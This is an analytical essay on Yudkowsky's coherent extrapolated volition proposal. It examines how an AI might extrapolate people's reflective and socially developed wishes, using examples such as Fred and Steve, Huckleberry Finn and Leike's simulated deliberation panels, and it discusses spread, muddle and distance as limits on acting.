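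They criticize training AI on people's approval. People tend to approve of answers that fit what they already believe, and many of those beliefs are wrong. For example, the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who have had vaccines. An AI trained on approval would learn to repeat such mistakes, which is a bit like handing Fred box A. They think that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false helps only partly, because people's existing beliefs can distort the answer. They would rather score the AI's forecasts against what happens and grade its advice by results chosen in advance, such as whether patients recover.

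Kazeev and Phan argue that "knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence, so that half of their floor is "CEV's machinery made explicit". They are right that builders can test accuracy and competence now, whereas nobody can test what Fred would want after fifty more years. But an AI could know exactly where the diamond was and not care whether Fred got it. "Knew more" is about what Fred would want if he had the AI's knowledge, and a forecasting score doesn't measure that.

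In Kazeev and Phan's scheme, the user's goal decides what counts as success, and they treat disputes over the goal as legitimate differences of values. This works for Fred with the boxes, who has a goal, but hunter-gatherer Fred has no goal for AI code, so the scheme doesn't answer his question. Kazeev and Phan would probably count that as an advantage, since they object that coherent extrapolated volition requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

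They also consider the objection that their floor is a set of Western, post-Enlightenment values. They grant that they are arguing from within a tradition, but reply that accuracy depends on reality, not on what a population prefers. The people of the Islets might still object, but they would have the same complaint about "knew more", which also replaces their beliefs with the AI's.

The two proposals disagree about kind lies. Patients may be more likely to keep taking a treatment if their doctor exaggerates how well it works. An AI following extrapolated volition would tell such lies if it concluded that well-informed people would endorse them. Kazeev and Phan forbid such lies regardless of what idealized people would want. By Yudkowsky's 2004 argument, this makes their floor another short list of principles that its writers may have got wrong. However, they propose publishing each version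 of the floor with its reasons, so that the people it affects can challenge it. That would allow corrections as long as people still control how the AI is trained.

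## Fred and Steve: "more the people we wished we were"

More knowledge and more time to think can correct Fred's beliefs and plans, but a person can be well informed and still be spiteful. Yudkowsky's next phrase, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with the parts of themselves that people would rather be without. He thinks any human is "inconsistent under reflection", meaning that everyone would change something about themselves, major or minor, if they could.

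His example involves a man called Steve, whom Fred would like to kill.

### Two ways to want Steve dead

In the first version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think murdering Steve on Fred's behalf would help Fred. He adds that he wouldn't kill Steve anyway, since he needn't help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He deliberately leaves out Steve's interests because he only wants to know whether the killing would help Fred.

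This version suggests a simple rule, which is to follow a person's conscious beliefs over their hidden impulses. That rule fails in the second version, where Fred has consciously decided to murder Steve. When someone asks him why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. A human helper would have little to go on except Fred's word, but Yudkowsky allows the AI to look inside Fred's mind, where it examines five things:

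1. Fred's stated belief: he holds that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. His hope for himself: he wants to grow someday into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
3. How that hope develops: it will probably deepen over the years, even after Fred realizes that the celestial beings are a myth.
4. The history of the desire: Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk about protecting others is a rationalization.
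5. What Fred would think with less hatred: he would give up the desire and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include his decision to kill Steve.

The last two findings test Fred's stated reason. The AI imagines Fred with less hatred but the same opinion of what Steve does to people. If this Fred still wanted to kill Steve, protecting others would be at least part of his real reason. He doesn't, so the original Fred's wish to kill Steve came from hatred. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether Steve actually hurts people. If Steve does, the calmer Fred would probably want him stopped in another way.

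These two findings wouldn't be enough without the others. The AI could also imagine a Fred who kept his hatred but had less compassion, and predict that this Fred would be ashamed of ever having hesitated. Each imagined Fred would be horrified by the other. The AI has reason to reduce the hatred rather than the compassion because Fred himself thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill and hopes to lose it. The third finding makes this hope more credible, because it doesn't depend on Fred's false belief in celestial beings.

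Yudkowsky doesn't say how much hatred to remove. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes of impulses that would play "lesser relative roles" in the people we wished we were, which suggests weakening them rather than removing them. Fred might still kill Steve if he were slightly calmer, but might just want him locked up if he were much calmer. Fred hopes to hate nobody, but a man with no hatred would be very different from the Fred who is asking for help.

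### Is this like the diamond?

Yudkowsky rates the conclusion about Steve as medium-distance, meaning Fred would need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious to him in retrospect. He suspects that this is partly because people can't edit their own emotions. If they did so routinely, he thinks, Fred's regret after removing his hatred would seem just like his regret after learning that the diamond was in box B, and people would consider the extrapolation short.

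The comparison with the diamond case only partly works. Learning where the diamond is gives Fred a fact and leaves his wish for a diamond unchanged. Removing his hatred changes what he wants, and changing what someone wants can easily make them regret any choice. If Fred took a pill that doubled his hatred, he would regret having spared Steve.

Arbital describes a pill that makes you think it is right to secretly murder 12-year-olds. It would be absurd to call the pill good because the murders will be all right once you have taken it. In Yudkowsky's moral theory, therefore, what is right for you depends on your mind as it is now, and changing your mind with a pill doesn't change what is right. The same restriction seems necessary in Fred's case. His regret after losing his hatred counts because the Fred of today wants to lose it.

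### Wanting to want

Yudkowsky states the general idea as "We may want things we don't want to want." The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous in his 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014) treat as the standard source in *Desires and Beliefs*. Yudkowsky doesn't mention Frankfurt, but his idea has the same structure. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as kill Steve, and a second-order desire is a desire about your own desires, such as Fred's wish not to hate anyone.

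Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who craves the drug and wants not to crave it. The craving wins, and the addict takes the drug against his own will, in a sense. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who also takes the drug but doesn't care which of his desires wins. (Frankfurt calls the wish for a particular desire to win a "second-order volition", which is a narrower use of the word "volition" than Yudkowsky's.)

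Fred is like the unwilling addict. If he were a wanton, he would hate Steve and have no opinion about whether he should. "More the people we wished we were" would then have no effect on him, because there would be no person he wished he were. A later case covers whether the proposal could still work if a large share of humanity were like that.

Frankfurt was asking what makes a person's will free. He didn't claim that second-order desires are always good, and he pointed out that they need not express a moral view. In a later lecture, published by the Tanner Lectures (2005), he also described a drawback of having them. People notice what they feel and may want to stay as they are or to be different, and this inner division makes them less spontaneous and exposes them to psychological disorders.

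A wish to be different can be part of what is wrong with someone. A person with anorexia may wish that she never felt hungry. If second-order desires always won, the AI would work out what she would want without her hunger, which would be a terrible way to help her. Yudkowsky can reply that wishes about yourself can also be corrected, because he includes things "we wouldn't want to want if we knew more, thought faster". This would help if her wish came from a mistake about food, but less if she already knew the medical facts, as many people with anorexia do.

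The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic difficulty in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so when Fred wants to kill Steve and also wants not to hate, he has two conflicting desires, and it isn't clear why the one about another desire should take priority. Watson thought the important difference was between what a person desires and what they value, meaning what they judge worth wanting. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire.

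Yudkowsky's example is an easy case on either view. Fred wishes he didn't hate, and he believes that hatred is morally no reason to kill. His wish will strengthen with time, and he would be horrified if he looked back. All of this counts against acting on his hatred, so it makes little difference which philosopher's test the AI uses. The tests would give different answers for someone who believes that revenge is a duty, has no wish to lose that belief, and has never been able to bring himself to hurt anyone.

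### Human and humane

Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what, "being human, we wish we were". Fred's hatred of Steve and his wish to stop hating are both human, but only the wish is humane. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on people's aspiration to be humane as well as on their humanity.

Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes compassion, fairness and serene wisdom, but also sexuality, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", and he doesn't imagine humane people as saints. Becoming more the person you wished you were needn't make you solemn, since few people wish they had never enjoyed a prank.

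The word "humane" is a risky choice, though, because it ordinarily means kind. In the essay it means whatever people wish they were, which is the same thing only if people wish to be kind. Yudkowsky hopes they do, but he doesn't build that into the definition. A reader who takes "humane" in its usual sense will think the proposal guarantees a kind result.

Yudkowsky considers and rejects biasing the AI towards positive emotions, so that it extrapolates compassion but not hatred. He asks, "whence came your decision that compassion was positive, and hate wasn't?" The decision came from a human mind judging its own emotions. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI extrapolate that ability to judge than have the programmers write down one of its results. He makes the same objection to the Ten Commandments.

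### Detroit, Salt Lake City or Australia

Becoming the person you wish you were can make your wishes harder or easier to predict. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread".

Extrapolating the person someone wishes they were can be hard because one undecided question affects many others. Suppose Fred can't decide whether he would rather be a gentle healer or a feared warrior. His choice would affect whom he marries, where he lives, how he treats Steve, and perhaps, as Yudkowsky puts it, "hundreds or millions of other decisions". An AI that tried to extrapolate Fred's wish to be a better person would get two very different Freds, so the extrapolation would have a lot of spread.

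Considering who a person wishes they were can make their volition easier to predict, because a settled ideal can decide questions that are otherwise open. Yudkowsky's example is a person who is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. He doesn't explain why being nicer would lead them there. From the person's present preferences, the AI could only make two roughly equal guesses, but if it also considers their wish to be nicer, it can predict that they would choose Australia.

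This answer may be more certain, but that doesn't make it easier for the person to accept. Someone choosing between two American cities may be surprised to hear that they want to live in Australia. The answer wouldn't make sense to them until they understood how being nicer would change them.

### Who decides what "wiser" means

Fred's wish to hate less gives the AI a direction. Many people have vaguer ideals, such as wanting to be wiser, and the AI needs their definition of the ideal. Yudkowsky handles these cases with the stages from his "flongy" answer to Samantha Atkins, in which a better-informed Fred defines wisdom first and the wiser Fred who results defines it again.

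Each definition comes from the previous stage, so the process never uses a definition it doesn't have yet. Yudkowsky thinks the process can settle into a steady state, where the wiser person would choose the same definition again. He compares it to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self. A wise version of you at the top can't reach down "like a skyhook" and lift you up.

Extrapolation that starts from a person's present judgment can still go beyond what they already believe. Yudkowsky says there may be good in him that he doesn't know about but would recognize if someone showed it to him. The ability to recognize it has to come from his present self.

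A steady state shows only that a definition is stable. Suppose Fred thinks that wisdom is obeying the elders of the Islets. A Fred who is wiser in this sense obeys them more and still defines wisdom as obeying them. The process settles immediately, and nothing improves. Starting with more knowledge gives some protection, since a Fred who knew more might discover that the elders were wrong about celestial beings and much else. But more facts may not help him if he has arranged his beliefs so that no fact counts against the elders.

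*Recognising the importance of preference change (2022)* makes a related point about idealized preferences, or what a person would want with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. These requirements are themselves preferences about preferences, since "full information" can be part of the ideal only if somebody prefers informed wishes to uninformed ones. The paper concludes that you can't define a person's best interests without considering which of their own preferences they endorse.

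Yudkowsky agrees about this for hatred and wisdom, but his first two upgrades happen without Fred's permission. The process gives the imagined Fred more knowledge before asking whether he wants it. Yudkowsky has to begin somewhere, and most people prefer to act on true beliefs. He also says that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want included, so the AI asks "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it asks what kind of AI Fred wants. Fred can therefore exclude his hatred of Steve, but it isn't obvious that he can also exclude the added knowledge.

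### No extra votes for the wise

Atkins's suggestion is appealing because it could let the AI skip much of the extrapolation. If some people are already wiser and kinder than others, which Yudkowsky calls a widespread human perception, the AI could give their wishes more weight.

Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving wiser people more weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". The AI could give more weight to people who judge themselves to be wise and kind, but he doesn't think it should. The programmers could write their own test for wisdom, but he says this would be "taking over the world by proxy", since whoever writes the test in effect chooses the winners. He accepts that people's extrapolated wishes could favour giving the wise more weight, but a majority of those wishes would first have to decide how to judge wisdom.

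So Yudkowsky allows unequal weights as a result but not as a starting point. His last argument is that even the wisest people alive may not be wise enough, so the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and if it can extrapolate them, it can extrapolate everyone. This is convincing if extrapolation works about equally well on everyone. It is weaker if some people have much further to go, because their extrapolated wishes would be less certain and the AI would rely more on its own guesses.

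The Alignment Forum post *coherent extrapolated dreaming* questions whether the AI would know what to extrapolate. The AI might imagine a person thinking about an issue for a long time or having better conversations, but time and conversation don't make everything wiser. The post argues that we have no theory of what in a person can become wise, and that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky can answer that he never meant to, since he wanted the AI to learn this from people's own judgment. But people can judge that someone has become wiser without knowing what made them so, and an AI would need to know that to predict the result of fifty imagined years.

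### Which part of Fred is in charge

Fred wishes he didn't hate Steve, so his wish takes precedence over his hatred. *Huckleberry Finn* describes the opposite case. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a sin. He writes a letter that would send his friend Jim back to slavery, feels better for having done what he thinks is right, and then tears it up because he can't bring himself to send it. Huck thinks he has failed. If you asked him what sort of person he wished he was, he might well describe someone who would have sent the letter.

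Most readers think that Huck's sympathy was better than his conscience, but "were more the people we wished we were" favours his conscience, at least on a first reading. To get the right answer, the AI has to correct Huck's ideal before using it, by working out what he would think of slavery if he knew more and had argued about it for longer. That might well work, because his view of slavery depends on many falsehoods adults have told him. But then the right answer would come from knowledge and argument, while his wish to be a better person would have supported the wrong one.

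On Arbital, Yudkowsky later replaced "more the people we wished we were" with perfect self-knowledge and more power to control or change oneself. Self-knowledge includes knowing the history of Fred's desire. In an example much like Fred's, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing they do it out of the goodness of their heart. A printout of their emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

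The AI could show an imagined Fred what is going on in his head, let him change it, and work out what he would do. This is less intrusive than having the AI turn down Fred's hatred. But the imagined Fred might get rid of his doubts about killing Steve instead. Seeing what is in his head could also discredit his good motives as well as his bad ones. For example, his hope of becoming a celestial being may have begun as a wish to impress the elders.

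Self-control is harder to define than self-knowledge, because it requires one part of a person to control another. With more self-control, Huck might have sent the letter. Arbital acknowledges that someone would have to say which part should be in control, but doesn't settle which. The 2004 phrase gives control to the part that wishes, though Huck's case shows that this can be the wrong part.

### When the ideal is cruel

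Huck's ideal is mistaken, but he is a kind boy. Suppose instead that Fred belongs to a sect that kills unbelievers. He sometimes pities them, is ashamed of it, and hopes to become someone who feels no pity. Every finding in the original case could then be reversed. Fred believes that pity is never a reason to spare anyone, his hope of losing it deepens every year, and if the AI reduces his pity, he is horrified that he ever hesitated.

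Yudkowsky's best reply is the third finding. He expects the original Fred's hope to outlast his belief in celestial beings. The AI would have to check whether the fanatic's hope would also outlast his belief in the sect. Many cruel ideals depend on claims about what gods want or what a group has done, and those claims are often false. A fanatic who stopped believing them might be glad that he had once felt pity.

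Some cruel ideals may not depend on any false claim. A man who admires strength and despises weakness could have all the AI's information and still wish he were harder. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have ruled this out. He writes that extrapolating volition "seeks out the light in human nature", then adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

Kazeev and Phan see this as a weakness of the whole approach. They call the proposal "volitional all the way down" because its standard of correctness is always what people would want, and nothing outside people's wishes limits the result.

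Their own minimum standard would do little about the cruel man, however. They defend it on the ground that accurate beliefs and predictable rules make almost any goal easier to reach, including his, so it concerns means and not ends. Their AI wouldn't lie or break the law for him, which is a real limit, but they say no more than Yudkowsky does about whether it is better to feel pity than not to.

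Someone could add "and pity is good" to their standard. Yudkowsky would ask where that judgment came from, and it came from people who aren't like the cruel man. Under his proposal, their judgment already counts as part of their own volitions, but not as part of the cruel man's. If the AI were working for the cruel man alone, the phrase "more the people we wished we were" would not stop him from becoming worse. But the AI is supposed to act on what many people would want, including Steve.

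## A person deciding alone: "had grown up farther together"

The fourth phrase, "had grown up farther together", requires the AI to try to predict how people would affect one another. Otherwise, the AI could give Fred more knowledge, more time to think and less hatred without considering anyone else. Yudkowsky writes that the AI shouldn't work out who you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", and he gives two reasons.

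One reason to include other people in the model is accuracy. People predictably deal with other people, so a model that leaves this out describes somebody who doesn't exist. Fifty years in a padded cell would change Fred a great deal, and much of what he wanted at the end would come from the isolation, so removing everyone else wouldn't reveal what he is like underneath.

The other reason is that social forces can make people nicer, and the AI should include those forces. Suppose Fred spends a year in his cell thinking about Steve. He may know every fact about Steve, but Steve never answers back, and nobody tells Fred that he is being unfair, as somebody outside the cell probably would.

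Yudkowsky thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he points out how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. A lone thinker couldn't have ended that rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that individuals can't change what counts as appropriate behaviour between strangers alone, but that people acting together can.

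But society also made the bus rule and enforced it. Leibo and colleagues describe norms as patterns of behaviour that a society's habits of approval and disapproval bring about. They write that a shared sense of what is appropriate often helps people cooperate but can also keep bad behaviour in place. Huckleberry Finn's town taught him that helping Jim escape was a sin, but travelling with Jim stopped him from sending the letter. Yudkowsky's second reason therefore depends on kind influences winning more often than cruel ones. The history of moral progress gives some support for that, but he doesn't argue for it in any detail.

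### What the AI would have to model

Yudkowsky says the process should extrapolate everything that changes people's choices, including moral argument, emotion and "the memes we argue together". A meme, in this older sense, is an idea or habit that spreads because people copy it.

In conversation, Fred could find out what being hated is like for Steve. In an argument, he would have to answer objections he would never have thought of himself. Imitation doesn't require reasons, so Fred may pick up a friend's patience or contempt without either of them noticing. Ideas also don't spread on merit alone, since people repeat a catchy slogan more readily than a careful qualification.

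The AI has to extrapolate Fred and Steve together, because what Fred thinks tomorrow depends on what Steve says today, which depends on what Fred said yesterday. The six billion people alive in 2004 formed about 18 billion billion possible pairs. Most of those pairs would never meet, but the AI would still have to estimate which ones would talk.

People also influence each other in ways that are hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People follow this norm and notice when somebody breaks it, but can't state it as a single rule. An AI that modelled only what people say to each other would miss such influences.

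Yudkowsky admits that social interaction is "probably intractable for real-world prediction", but says it is no more so than individual volition. He therefore asks only for what is predictable and an estimate of how uncertain the rest is.

Yudkowsky expects a whole population to be easier to predict than one person, which seems too optimistic. This is often true when individual errors cancel out, but they cancel less well when people copy one another, because a small early error can then push everyone in the same direction. A mistake about Fred affects only the estimate of Fred if he is alone, but it spreads to the estimates of everyone he persuades if he is talking to people.

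### The trash-talk television show

The AI needn't include every social influence. Yudkowsky says the process may judge some "not worth extrapolating" and needn't search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

A superintelligence that modelled fifty years of culture might well discover such a show, and people might find it harder to stop watching than anything a studio has made. If the AI then imagined humanity watching it for decades, the show would strongly influence the resulting wishes.

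Yudkowsky's two reasons for including other people lead to opposite conclusions about television. Accuracy is a reason to keep it in, since people do watch it, while the hope of making people nicer is a reason to take it out. He can consistently take it out, because the extrapolation was never a forecast of what people will actually do. But once he does, accuracy no longer decides which influences to include.

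Somebody therefore has to judge which influences are worth having, and Yudkowsky leaves that to the people whose wishes the AI is extrapolating. The programmers can't do it, because he refused to let them extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, and choosing people's influences for them would be much the same. He says social forces are taken into account "if we want them to be," just as Fred's hatred of Steve counts only if Fred would want it to.

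This answer depends on when the AI asks. If it asks Fred at the start, he may refuse to hear from anyone outside the Islets, and so rule out the conversations that would have shown him his mistakes. If it asks after fifty imagined years, he may have watched the show every night and come to think it is the best thing that ever happened to the Islets.

Yudkowsky's method for defining wisdom suggests a way around this. The AI could give Fred more knowledge and time to think, ask him which influences he wants, let those in, and ask again. This works fairly well for the television show, because a Fred who knew what the show did to its viewers could turn it down before he was hooked. It works less well for influences that people can't judge from outside. Fred might read everything ever written about friendship and still not know what he would be giving up by refusing it.

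Another difficulty is that an influence involves at least two people. Fred's hatred is his own, so it makes sense to ask only Fred whether to include it. But if Fred doesn't want to hear Steve's opinions and Steve wants Fred to hear them, the essay doesn't specify whose wish decides.

Yudkowsky's views on how people should live after a superintelligence arrives offer a hint. He once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect that one person has on another without consent, but he later became unsure because this would remove a lot of human nature, not all of it bad. If he took the same view of the imagined society, Fred couldn't keep Steve out altogether. That may be for the best, since people often learn most from conversations they would rather have avoided.

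### Three meanings of "together"

"Grown up farther together" could describe at least three procedures:

- **Improved company:** the AI imagines Fred growing up among wiser and kinder people, then does the same for everyone else, one at a time.
- **One developing society:** the AI imagines all living people at once, changing and influencing one another.
- **A statistical estimate:** the AI estimates what a population would come to want, without following any particular person.

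Improved company is the easiest to picture, but the essay gives it little support. Whoever picked the company would have a large influence on the result, and Yudkowsky didn't want the programmers to have that power. He does mention a hand-picked society, an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people from "the 99% niceness bracket", but only as something to try if extrapolating real humanity fails, and he warns against flipping through alternatives until one suits you. When he applies the phrase to himself, he imagines having grown up farther "with you all", meaning the people who actually exist.

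Yudkowsky is trying to define one developing society. He says he describes the process as a detailed extrapolation of "individual minds and their social interaction" because that is what he wants to approximate.

Yudkowsky expects the AI to approximate a population's volition with a statistical estimate, and he guesses that even very crude models of individuals might get some things right. This is a bit like polling a few thousand people to estimate how the whole electorate would vote. A pollster can later check the estimate against the election result, but the AI would have no such result to check against.

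Yudkowsky accepts that the estimate could differ from what any individual, or even a humankind that had actually grown up, would decide. He would like to know that his own choices had counted, because that would give him a sense of participation, but he doubts the proposal needs this.

Later descriptions of the proposal often leave other people out. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, treat Yudkowsky's extrapolation as a way of correcting errors. In their example, someone opposes a tax law because they think it will raise their taxes, when it would lower them. As in the diamond case, a person could correct this error without contact with anyone else.

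The three conditions in Arbital's restatement don't require other people either. Since the imagined Fred considers all the arguments, he doesn't need Steve to make them. But alone, he loses every influence that isn't an argument, such as a good example, a friendship or the embarrassment of being caught out. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to include at least some of these influences, though some people would gladly exclude them because they think only reasons should change a person's mind.

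Konya and colleagues also mention a philosophical dispute about what makes a will collective. Some people think it only has to be about things that affect the group, while others think it has to come from shared intentions or from discussion. On the stricter view, adding up the wishes of billions of people who each decided alone wouldn't tell you what humanity wants, and estimating the outcome of a discussion that never took place might not either.

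### Simulating a small group

The essay doesn't explain how to simulate people growing up together, but Jan Leike, who was then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, later suggested how to simulate a small group of them. Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, a Korean translation of his proposal, presents the idea as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition. It has four steps:

1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should answer somebody who asks about abortion.
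2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss the questions with one another, with an AI assistant to look up facts. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given what they wrote about themselves.
4. Have copies of the model, each with a different background, discuss new questions and reach a compromise or take a vote.

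Leike wants simulations because real citizens' panels cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and an AI may face millions of such questions. He estimates that a language model of the time could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for a dollar. He would test the simulation by comparing its decisions with those of real panels. He would also rerun it with different participants to see how much the result depends on who takes part.

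He runs into the same problem as the television filter. Making the simulated people more willing to compromise than real people are would produce more agreement, but they would represent real people less faithfully. The same applies to making them smarter, because people's values tend to change as they become more educated and learn to think critically.

Leike's simulated people don't grow up, though. He says a full version of Yudkowsky's proposal would need them to revise their views over time, as real people do when they make moral progress, and that this was technically hard. His version represents people's present values. When those values change, someone has to record new discussions, so moral progress happens no faster than among humans.

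Yudkowsky reports no trial of his proposal and cites no experiments on group discussion, so his essay has no figures on whether talking together would bring people's views closer.

### Disagreement, luck and copying

Leibo and colleagues doubt that talking could resolve every disagreement. They cite Yudkowsky's essay when describing the view that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They think societies have ways of settling conflicts, which is why they work despite disagreements that "cannot be argued away".

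That picture doesn't quite fit the 2004 essay, in which Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. He says extrapolation might remove disagreements caused by factual mistakes, poor reasoning, unwanted impulses and decisions people wouldn't want included, but he doesn't list growing up together as a cure. But Leibo and colleagues do raise a difficulty for modelling one developing society. Fifty imagined years would include conflicts, and the AI would have to decide whether the imagined people have courts and elections, and what happens when one side refuses to accept the result.

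Discussion can also push people apart. If people who mildly distrust outsiders talk mostly to one another, they hear many new reasons for distrust and few against it, and may become more extreme, which social psychologists call group polarization. People may also conform, agreeing in public until they forget their doubts. The filter might help with either problem, since most people wouldn't want their volition to include opinions they adopted under pressure, but people who conform don't always notice it.

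Letting people influence one another also makes the result depend more on luck. Suppose people are evenly split between two policies, A and B, and the AI imagines a thousand possible histories. If everyone decides alone, about half of them choose A in every history. If they influence one another strongly, 95% might choose A in five hundred of the histories and 95% might choose B in the others, perhaps because of who happened to speak first. An AI that looked at only one history would find overwhelming agreement, even though humanity was as likely to want B as A. Yudkowsky's requirement to calculate the spread deals with this, provided that the AI compares histories instead of just counting people's choices within one.

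People who have influenced one another no longer provide independent evidence. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If a hundred of them copy the first person, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

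Yudkowsky could reply that wanting something isn't like answering a factual question. If everyone would come to want a thing, they would all want it, whatever led them to. As a check, the AI could work out both what Fred would want alone and what he would want in company, and look closely at where the two differ. This would show which of his wishes depend on other people, but not whether those people had improved or misled him.

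The reply also doesn't cover the AI's own mistakes, since what people would want is a factual question that the AI could get wrong. If the AI modelled a billion people separately and they agreed, that would be some evidence that it had modelled them correctly. But if they all got the wish from one imagined preacher, and the AI was wrong about him, their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

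## The banana and the cheesecake: muddle, spread, distance and their effect

The AI would predict some of people's wishes better than others. It might be nearly certain that Fred would rather not be poisoned, but unable to predict whom he would want to marry after fifty more years. Yudkowsky therefore defines three quantities, spread, muddle and distance, for different ways an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action. He wants the AI to act less forcefully as they increase. He calls all three "ad hoc" and expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

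### Wanting a banana tomorrow

Spread is unpredictability. The AI may predict that you will want a banana tomorrow, that you won't, or only that there is a 30% chance you will. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, from facts the AI doesn't know, or from calculations that would take too long. A better AI could reduce the uncertainty from missing facts and long calculations, but not from quantum randomness.

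Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain that you wanted a banana. The AI might predict both reactions perfectly, so there is no spread, but you will be dissatisfied whether or not it gives you the banana. If there is instead a 30% chance that you will want a banana, which is spread, the AI can wait until tomorrow and see, but waiting doesn't resolve muddle.

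You can still help a person whose preferences are muddled. Arbital notes that behavioural economists can produce circular preferences on purpose, by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. You could give the person with the circular pizza preferences whatever they would pick with all three toppings in front of them, or work out which one they would enjoy most. Arbital's list of unhelpful responses includes refusing to help them because their preferences are inconsistent.

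Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. Yudkowsky's levels fit the cases like this:

| Distance | How you would react now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is what you actually decided | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | You would readily agree if someone explained | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | You would need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious | Fred doesn't want to kill Steve |
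| Long | You would find it incomprehensible | Your distant future self prizes cheesecake |

Yudkowsky reserves the term "long distance" for wishes that are "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible". A proposal to ban meat may outrage someone who loves steak, but it isn't long-distance in this sense, because they understand it.

How hard a conclusion is to explain and how firm the steps toward it are can vary independently. A long mathematical proof could take you years to follow though every step may be certain, while "You would be happier in Lisbon" takes a second to explain and may be a wild guess. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to combine difficulty and firmness, so it isn't clear which of these conclusions is more distant.

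Extrapolating farther may also increase the spread. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argues that people's ideas of who they would like to be come from abstract thinking, which differs much more from person to person than their everyday choices do. The commenter would therefore combine people's wishes before extrapolating them. Yudkowsky guessed that people's medium-distance wishes about a need are more likely to converge the more obvious the need is.

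In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2005) supposed that very intelligent minds end up in one of a few stable outlooks, which he called attractors, and that a person's surroundings strongly affect which one they reach. Fred might become a pacifist after years with one group of friends and a nationalist after years with another. Goertzel was uncomfortable letting the AI pick whichever outlook most people would reach on average.

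Yudkowsky's rule is to leave options open where people's futures diverge, so the AI shouldn't simply pick the most common outlook. But how much Fred's futures seem to diverge depends on the surroundings the AI imagines for him, as with the choice of courses.

Goertzel suggested repeating the process. Humanity would study the first extrapolation, a second machine would extrapolate the people who had studied it, and so on, until successive results agreed for a few rounds. This would give living people a part in the decision, which he wanted. It would work less well as a check on accuracy, because reading a prediction about themselves may lead people to agree with it.

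### Saying no is easier than saying yes

Yudkowsky uses "influence" to mean whatever the AI does to the world to serve wishes that people's extrapolated volitions share. This case concerns why the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The next case covers how many people have to share a wish, and how strongly.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the narrower the range of futures the AI wants to avoid, the less agreement it needs, and the more distant the imagined people whose warning it can accept. It needs more agreement to steer people into a narrower range. If there were a thousand possible futures, ruling out ten would leave people 990 to choose from, while steering everyone into a particular ten would rule out the other 990.

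This also keeps someone from disguising an order as a precaution by rewording "make everyone eat cheesecake" as the equivalent "prevent anyone from going without cheesecake". Both wordings leave the same narrow range of futures, so both should need wide agreement. But nobody has a natural way to count futures, so in less obvious cases the AI would need some other way to judge how narrow a range is.

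Yudkowsky adds that distance, muddle and spread should weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no". He says the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He doesn't argue for this at length. The best reason seems to be that a mistaken delay is often easier to correct than a mistaken action, since people can usually act later.

### The cheesecake

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that extrapolates humanity so far that the result is a "Power", something too strong and strange for anyone alive to understand. In his example, there is an 80% probability that these distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, "for no reason our current selves can comprehend". He says this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

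Yudkowsky gives no figures apart from the 80%, so the discounts and threshold below are invented for illustration. Suppose the AI multiplies the probability of a wish by a discount for distance, and acts only if the result is at least 0.3.

| Proposed act | Probability | Discount for distance | Result | Does the AI act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage people to eat more cheesecake | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
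| Stop people from destroying cheesecakes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes |

The same prediction about the same distant selves leads the AI to protect cheesecake but not to promote it. With a discount of 0.3 for prevention, the result would be 0.24 and the AI would not protect cheesecake either, so its decision depends heavily on numbers that somebody would have to choose.

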